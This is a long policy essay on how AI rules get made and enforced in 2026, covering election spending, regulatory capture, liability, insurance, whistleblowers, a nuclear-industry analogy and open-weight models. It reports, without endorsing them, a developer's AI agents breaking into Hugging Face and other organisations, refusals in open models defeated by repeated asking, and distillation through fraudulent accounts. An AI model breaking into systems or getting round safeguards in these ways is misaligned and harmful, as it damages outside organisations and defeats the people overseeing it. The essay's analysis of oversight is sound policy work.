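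The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a New York seat in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Industry money may not have decided the result, since Lasher was the favourite anyway and a former mayor had contributed $10 million to support him, according to Fortune (2026).

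In November, Leading the Future lost a Senate race in South Carolina on which it had spent $4.8 million, its largest outlay in the general election. Gage counts three competitive races that it entered and lost, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina as competitive. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two bills, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

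Party affiliation explains most of this pattern. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that backed Democrats in close races would have looked successful however much it spent. Win rates are also misleading in safe seats, because AI groups usually support sitting members, who nearly always win. A better test would compare similar races with and without spending by these groups, but nobody appears to have published one.

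### Can votes outlast money?

Polls differ on how much voters cared about AI. Just before the election, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5 per cent of respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In another poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though more people said this of other issues, such as the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*). Both can be true, because a voter can care about AI and still care more about the cost of living. Trahan (2026), who has a bill that would benefit from public support for AI rules, interprets the result as showing that support in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*.

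Votes had a clearer effect on data centres. In 40 of 41 local ballot measures, voters chose to ban, pause or restrict them. A developer needs land and permission from a particular town, and residents can refuse permission. They know who else would be affected, they expect to bear the noise and the electricity bills, and they don't need to persuade Congress. This fits Khan's point that the ability to organise is a source of power. But blocking a data centre doesn't make any model safer, and the developer may build somewhere else.

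In Congress, voters have to act through politicians whose attention may move on. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for Democrats, with ten House races and one Senate race apparently still undecided. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats must find four or five Republicans. President Trump can still veto a bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if Democrats won every undecided race, they would need 24 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

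Their new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents without the president. WilmerHale expects them to ask whether industry pressure affected decisions on chip exports, and to look into companies' donations to the White House ballroom. These inquiries could uncover the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss's third test requires.

Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a strong AI law early in 2027, partly because its members will be less afraid of industry money. They could be less afraid even if the money worked better than it seemed to, since the threat depends on what politicians believe. But the donors can easily try again. All the AI groups together spent $72.3 million, about what OpenAI alone took in every two days in 2025, and Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to return in 2028. Supporters of regulation gained an advantage from the votes in November.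 To keep it, they need to get a law passed before voters lose interest, because repealing a law is much harder for an industry than blocking one.

### Could strict rules help the largest developers?

Leading the Future's supporters have their own theory of regulatory capture, in which regulation protects large companies from small ones. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers supported the ban because it removed their legal competition.

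A rule can protect both the public and the market leader. In 2009, Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, supported a law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law required the agency's permission for most new products but let older ones stay on sale, and its limits on advertising made it harder for other brands to catch up. It also gave the agency real power over a deadly product.

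Fixed costs are the main way an AI rule could shut out rivals. A rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would take about 0.15 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but 40 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million. The state laws largely avoid this by exempting small developers from most of the duties.

Large developers have supported some rules and opposed others. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, which could have protected OpenAI from newcomers. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which exempted small developers and so offered large ones no such protection in return for complying. This is what we would expect if large developers favor rules that keep out competitors, though OpenAI may simply have thought the bill was bad.

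Anthropic is a harder case because it pays for campaigns in favour of stronger rules. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), Molly White, a researcher and critic of the industry, says the fight between the campaign groups mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. A rule requiring more safety staff would probably cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival with few. But a law that let the government block models would also apply to Anthropic, whose models were the first that Washington took off the market.

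Reading a rule's text is more useful than guessing at its supporters' motives. A rule that exempts existing models, charges every company the same large fee or limits the number of licences may protect the largest developers, whoever supports it. Costs that rise with a company's size, like SB 1047's penalties, do much less to protect them. So far, there is more evidence of companies weakening AI rules than of companies using strict rules against rivals, partly because the United States has had few strict rules.

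### How mid-sized banks got lighter supervision

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered closer supervision of every bank with more than $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank had about $40 billion in 2015, when its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked senators to raise the threshold. He argued that banks like his were low-risk and that the extra compliance work would leave less money for lending.

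In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion with votes from both parties. It let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 the Fed also relaxed many of those. Silicon Valley Bank then grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion in two years.

The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. The government protected all deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and first estimated the cost to the insurance fund at about $20 billion.

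In April 2023, the Fed published a review led by Michael Barr, its head of supervision. He put the bank's own managers first among the causes of its failure. He also found that supervisors had failed to see how serious the problems were and had been too slow to force the bank to fix those they did see. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

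Barr's fourth finding was that the changes after 2018 had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Under the old rules, the bank would also have had to hold more cash and assets that it could easily sell. The review estimated that the bank would have been 17 per cent short of that requirement in February 2023, a month before it failed.

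There are good objections to blaming the law. Congress had left the Fed free to keep stricter rules, so the Fed's choices mattered at least as much. The Fed's stress tests, which model how a bank would cope with a crisis, mostly used scenarios in which interest rates fell, so they might have missed the danger even if the bank had taken them earlier. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, objected that the review was the work of one board member and that poor supervision was a better explanation than weak rules. Barr had helped to design the 2010 law that Congress relaxed, so he had a reason to defend it. But weak rules and weak supervision are hard to separate, because the same push for a lighter burden affected both.

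The case also doesn't clearly pass Carpenter and Moss's tests. The banks asked for a change and got it, but many people with no stake in a bank also thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. Barney Frank, for whom the 2010 law is partly named, also supported raising it. By 2018 he was on the board of Signature Bank, which later failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, but he said he had reached his view before he joined.

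Changing a threshold can have similar effects in AI. If the EU raised its compute threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^26, the stricter duties would no longer apply to a model the size of GPT-4 unless the Commission designated it individually. As with the banks, it might take years to learn whether the change mattered.

### What makes a rule harder to capture

No design can prevent capture, and most of the evidence comes from other industries. The research nonetheless points to several features that seem to help:

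- Companies cannot choose their regulator. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a federal agency with a reputation for leniency, which lived on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis.
- A second authority looks at the same company. Some American banks get alternate inspections from state and federal officials. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that the federal officials downgraded banks about twice as often. States aren't always the stricter side, so an AI law that keeps both has an advantage over one that picks either.
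- The regulator has its own experts and a budget that the industry can't easily cut.
- Officials publish their meetings with companies and the successive drafts of a rule. Outsiders can then see whether a company's suggestion made the rule weaker. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends this kind of openness, along with consulting a wide range of groups, as Birhane and colleagues report.
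- Independent groups can see the regulator's evidence and challenge its decisions. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed this in 1992 as a way to make a quiet deal between regulator and industry harder to keep.
- Officials have to wait before they take a job with a company they regulated. A long wait can also put off the engineers an AI regulator most needs to hire.

As another safeguard, the bank case suggests requiring a regulator to publish its reasons and the expected risks before it relaxes a threshold, and to check the result after a fixed time.

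The guidelines for the international tobacco treaty advise governments to meet the tobacco industry only when strictly necessary. An AI regulator could not keep that much distance, because it needs developers' models, records and staff to find out what a model can do. But it could still collect evidence from developers while excluding them from its decisions about what the rule should be.

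## Can lawsuits, insurers, rivals and employees enforce safety rules?

An AI company can lobby against a new law, but existing law already lets others act against it. Authors can sue, insurers can refuse cover, and engineers can report their employer. In Khan and Roy's terms, these are horizontal checks. They help only if someone has both the power to act and a reason to use that power to improve safety.

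### How authors won $1.5 billion

In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that this didn't excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic soon agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It was then the largest known copyright settlement in the United States.

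Few authors could afford a lawsuit over $3,000. But Alsup had let these three sue as a class, on behalf of everyone who owned rights to a book on a fixed list. They also didn't have to prove what each copy had cost them, because copyright law normally sets damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful:

- lowest total: 480,000 × $750 = $360 million
- highest total: 480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion

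Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion that September, so a jury could in theory have awarded the authors damages worth more than a third of the company's value. The authors also had good evidence, because the files were on Anthropic's own systems and each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents.

Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole bill, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company can still train models on books it obtains lawfully. The writers who sued enforced a rule about how to acquire books, which is much easier to apply than a rule about how carefully to test a model.

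### Would the victims of an AI accident have the same power?

A person harmed by an AI model can usually sue for negligence, but has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Product liability is easier to prove, because the victim needs to show only that a defective product caused the harm. American courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her claim that the chatbot company Character.AI's app was a defective product that contributed to her son's suicide. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

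Some lawmakers have made such claims easier. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

The table compares the authors' position with two kinds of safety failure.

| | Pirated books | Break-in by a developer's own AI agents | Biological attack planned with a chatbot |
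|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Owners of the books on a list | A few organisations | Perhaps thousands of people with different injuries |
| Damages | A range set by law | Actual losses, which may be small | Possibly more than the developer owns |
| Evidence | Files on the developer's systems | Records on both sides | The attacker's chats, if the developer kept them |
| Main difficulty | The fair use defence | Proving carelessness | A criminal chose to carry out the attack |

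Hugging Face would have a fairly strong case against OpenAI over the July attack, and the SAFE draft's liability clause would make it stronger. But if repairs had cost Hugging Face $2 million (an invented figure), it might recover little more than that, which OpenAI could easily afford.

A catastrophe raises the opposite problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $2 trillion of damage, and a $500 million safety programme would prevent it. On average, the programme would save society $2 billion, but a developer with $200 billion to lose would save only $200 million, so it would lose money by paying for the programme. Liability therefore gives developers the weakest incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the worst accidents.

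### Insurers are leaving AI out

An insurer can demand precautions before anything goes wrong. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, for example, many insurers refused to cover companies whose staff could log in remotely with only a password.

Insurers might enforce safety rules for AI, but many are trying to avoid the risk instead. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional AI exclusions. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines widely enough to include models that write text or code. Insurers are cautious, Lyons writes, because they have little history of losses from which to set prices and because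 one fault can produce thousands of claims at once.

It is unclear how many policies now exclude AI. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the new wording, but that its uptake would become clear only as customers renewed. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). But some British insurers now explicitly promise AI cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

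The exclusions may also be hard to apply. Proving whether AI was involved in an incident can be difficult, according to EconoFact. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI. A factory that must bear its own AI losses has a reason to choose models carefully, which puts some pressure on developers. But Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses without limit. An indemnity puts the cost on the company best placed to prevent the harm, but it also gives the customer less reason to check the model.

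AI developers can buy little insurance compared with what they might owe. People quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* said OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another person put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

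A developer without insurance has to pay for its own accidents, which gives it a reason to be careful. But an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to inspect the developer or demand changes.

### When rivals speak up

A company is most likely to report another if it can see the violation, would gain from a penalty and has nothing similar to hide. Amazon reportedly warned officials about Fable 5 even though it owns part of Anthropic and rents chips to it, so business ties don't always prevent a report. Anthropic was badly placed to criticise OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, because Anthropic's own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

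Rivals can also agree to check each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published the faults they found. Both companies loosened some safeguards to make the tests possible. Either could have refused, and neither got to examine how the other ran its models internally.

Competition discourages a developer from being much more careful than its rivals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, suggests that Anthropic is unwilling to slow its research unless the whole industry does. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. Developers that privately agreed to slow down together could face a competition lawsuit, so they would probably want a government to arrange or approve the deal.

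### What employees risk by reporting

Employees can see violations long before a rival or a court does. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who work on catastrophic safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

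These protections cover reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

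Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also write that they fear the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

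Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

OpenAI had been in similar disputes before. In 2024, it dismissed two other researchers who had worked on safety, accusing them of leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that year that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. OpenAI had also made some departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped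 that practice in May 2024, after the practice became public.

Employees have far more power when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days. But the board they overruled was formally responsible for putting the company's mission before profit, and many of the staff stood to make money from a planned share sale that his departure had put in doubt.

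Resigning alone does much less. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before its listing and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him but stressed that the risk from current models was low. Anthropic cited its safety tests and policies in response, and went ahead with the listing.

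### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so public investors can now sue it if it misleads them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus counts harms as costs to Anthropic and leaves out how they would affect everyone else. The prospectus's risk warnings also protect the company, because investors who lose money on a risk it described will find it hard to claim they were deceived.

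But a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as possible when it has already happened. In 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to pay $350 million to shareholders who said it had concealed a flaw that exposed users' data. A developer that hid a serious escape by its models could face a similar claim. Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses* estimates that investors recovered about $100 billion through securities class actions over the past 30 years. That money compensates investors when bad news lowers the share price, and none of it goes to the people an accident hurts.

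Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) for failing to supervise safety. Boeing's directors settled one over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021. Their insurers paid, so the directors lost little.

Anthropic's investors have little voting power to replace its leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that an independent trust chooses most of the board, while a company set up by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This structure would help directors who wanted to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but it would also make careless directors hard to remove.

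Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good and the interests of people it affects against profit. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets investors sue over that duty if together they own at least $2 million of its shares. Large investors can easily own that much, but directors have a good defence if they made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

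SpaceX has made such lawsuits much harder. Its bylaws ban class actions and send the main kind of securities-fraud claim to private arbitration, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Fortune (2026) reports that only someone with at least 3 per cent of the shares can bring a derivative suit. In a company worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $30 billion. More than 330 other companies listed in the year after regulators began to allow arbitration clauses, and none adopted one, according to Chief Investment Officer. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect a court challenge.

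### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

American nuclear companies have a much stronger system for checking one another. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor's core melted. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson never reached the Pennsylvania operators. By the end of 1979, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

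About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, so a bad rating is embarrassing.

Companies accepted this because they feared another accident anywhere would close the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Most of the companies were also local monopolies, so they could show visitors from other plants how they worked without losing customers.

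Insurance gave nuclear operators another reason to care about one another's plants. After Three Mile Island, they set up a jointly owned insurer that requires members to belong to INPO and can consider INPO's ratings when setting prices. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's own liability insurance covers. The contribution can now exceed $150 million per reactor.

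INPO still needed a government regulator behind it. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant changed too little. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

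The industry's record improved. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Reactors' output rose from 56 per cent of capacity to about 90 per cent over a similar period. INPO probably helped, but every plant belonged to it, so there is no comparison group. The commission also tightened its rules after 1979. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that opening electricity markets to competition and consolidating ownership had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10 per cent.

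INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the commission had caught it. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential to encourage frankness, so the public has to trust its judgement.

### Could AI developers do the same?

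Applying the nuclear industry's conditions to AI gives a mixed result.

| What helped INPO | Do AI developers have it? |
|---|---|
| One company's accident threatened them all | Partly. The July attack led to calls for stricter rules on every developer, but a ban on one company's model sends customers to its rivals |
| Little competition for customers | No |
| Insurance that tied companies to one another's safety | No |
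| A regulator that could close a plant | Partly. Washington has used an emergency order, and the EU can have a model withdrawn |
| Agreement on what good practice looks like | Only for some subjects, such as protecting computers from theft |
| Few enough members to inspect them all | Yes |

The leading developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which four of them founded in 2023. Members use it to share research and information about threats, but it doesn't inspect or rate them. If it began to do so under present conditions, a member with a bad rating could ignore the rating or leave the forum without losing its customers or insurance.

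Congress could change that by copying the nuclear liability law. If each of the five largest American developers had to pay up to $10 billion after an accident at any of them, each would have a financial reason to want inspectors inside the other four. The $50 billion pool would not cover the worst catastrophes, but it would be more than 160 times the highest reported figure for OpenAI's AI insurance. Developers would still worry about their secrets, so a permanent staff of inspectors, banned from moving straight to a rival, would suit AI better than INPO's practice of borrowing engineers from other members.

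## Can rules reach open models and developers abroad?

Placing inspectors at the five largest American developers would not cover Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model so far. If someone later discovers that the model helps with serious cyberattacks, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

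An open model may refuse some dangerous requests, but these refusals are weak protection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open models in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

National rules can still reach some users through cloud providers, because the best open models are too big for a home computer. Amazon's Ergo, an American open model released on 1 December, has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 14 H100 chips. But renting 16 of these chips at $2 an hour each would cost only $32 an hour, too small an order for identity checks to pick out. People can run smaller models without a cloud provider. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient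 updates of 2025* found that the best open models for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

The White House's voluntary review of new models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models have safety benefits. In July, Hugging Face used a Chinese one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

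### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

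The lag in hacking is somewhat longer. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag of six to seven months with a newer open model.

These figures may understate how far open models lag. An undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models on material resembling the public questions. The figures also compare only released models, and the leading companies use better ones internally.

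Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that there is little point in restricting closed models that are good at hacking. AISI instead concludes that open models' lag behind closed ones gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. But most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, and open models would probably have overtaken today's closed ones long before then.

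### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights private doesn't stop rivals from copying a model by distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could also reach. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

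In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation, naming six Chinese developers and calling distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies also describe how requests pass through resellers that hide who sent them. Anthropic and the US government both have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copying helped.

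American developers want to stop distillation because it takes customers from them, so their commercial interests help with this safety problem. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history in October. Such edits had made it easier to extract the model's reasoning. But Chinese developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop, as *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out.

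By mid-October, the US government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List over distillation. China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese models. A listing would also leave much of the problem unsolved, because it restricts what Americans can send to a company but wouldn't remove that company's models from anyone's computer.

### Why thresholds lose their grip

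*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 a question to score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. If an attack that takes $1 million of AI use today became cheaper at the same rate, it would cost $77,000 in a year and about $5,900 in two. Real attacks may not follow the trend, since the tests consist of well-defined problems in maths, science and games.

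Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading closed models are getting cheaper too, which makes open models less of a commercial threat. This does little for safety, because a criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards will still choose an open one.

Training a model to a given capability also takes less computation each year. If better methods cut the amount needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, a common estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. New models with that capability would then start to fall below the EU's threshold as well as the American ones. Lawmakers could keep lowering the thresholds, but according to research Ansari cites, thresholds low enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

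Computation at the time of use makes this problem worse because the thresholds don't count it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor or restrict a model while it runs. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none is adequate when a capable state runs the model.

### The case that small budgets will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. They start from a published formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

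loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of training operations, and 1.7 is the loss that no model can get below. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss above 1.7 by only about 30 per cent.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for 10^20 operations. Better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. One developer never raises its budget, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. The formula then gives these results:

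| Years | Growing budget | Loss above the floor, fixed budget | Loss above the floor, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, because the richer developer can barely reduce its model's loss any further. People who only want to run a model catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model effectively nine times larger every year.

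The argument depends on both developers learning from the same kind of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate, since a richer developer could then teach its model skills that the text doesn't contain. A small difference in loss can also mean a large difference in ability. For example, only a tiny share of all text requires arithmetic, so being much better at it lowers the loss only slightly. In a contest such as hacking, a slight advantage may be enough to win every time.

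Another assumption is that the poorer developer gets the same algorithms. This is doubtful while companies keep their best methods secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. Among real models, cheap ones have closed much of the gap with the best on a general-knowledge test, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive.

Even if developers with small budgets catch up, the most dangerous capabilities still appear first where computing power is concentrated. Closed models have led all of AISI's hacking tests. In April 2026, two of them, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Gundlach and colleagues accept that there may be a "governance window" in which rules can target a few large developers.

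The window is more useful against some dangers than others. Software companies can use it to fix flaws, so a hacking model that arrives six months late may have fewer to exploit. But instructions for making a virus are just as dangerous six months later. For biological weapons, governments would have to use the time to control something other than models, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

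### What China's government enforces

Beijing can stop a Chinese company quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted a share sale worth more than $34 billion by Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to start. No AI developer in China could expect to outlast the government in a dispute.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register before launch if the service could influence public opinion. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The technical standard is much more exact than an American safety plan. It lists 31 risks, many of them political, and requires the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a bank of questions that it shouldn't answer. The model must also answer at least 95 per cent of a second set, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

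Chinese officials enforce these rules, and in the first stage of a 2025 campaign they acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that had skipped registration. But the rules mainly protect political control and public order. In September 2025, US government testers reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The testers worked for a rival government, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

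China's registration rules also don't cover research or services that are unavailable to the Chinese public. Even the rules Beijing cares about most may stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions China censors.

Beijing could order its developers to stop publishing weights, but it benefits from the practice. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot ran out of computing power and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. American chip controls may therefore give Chinese developers another reason to release models that nobody can withdraw.

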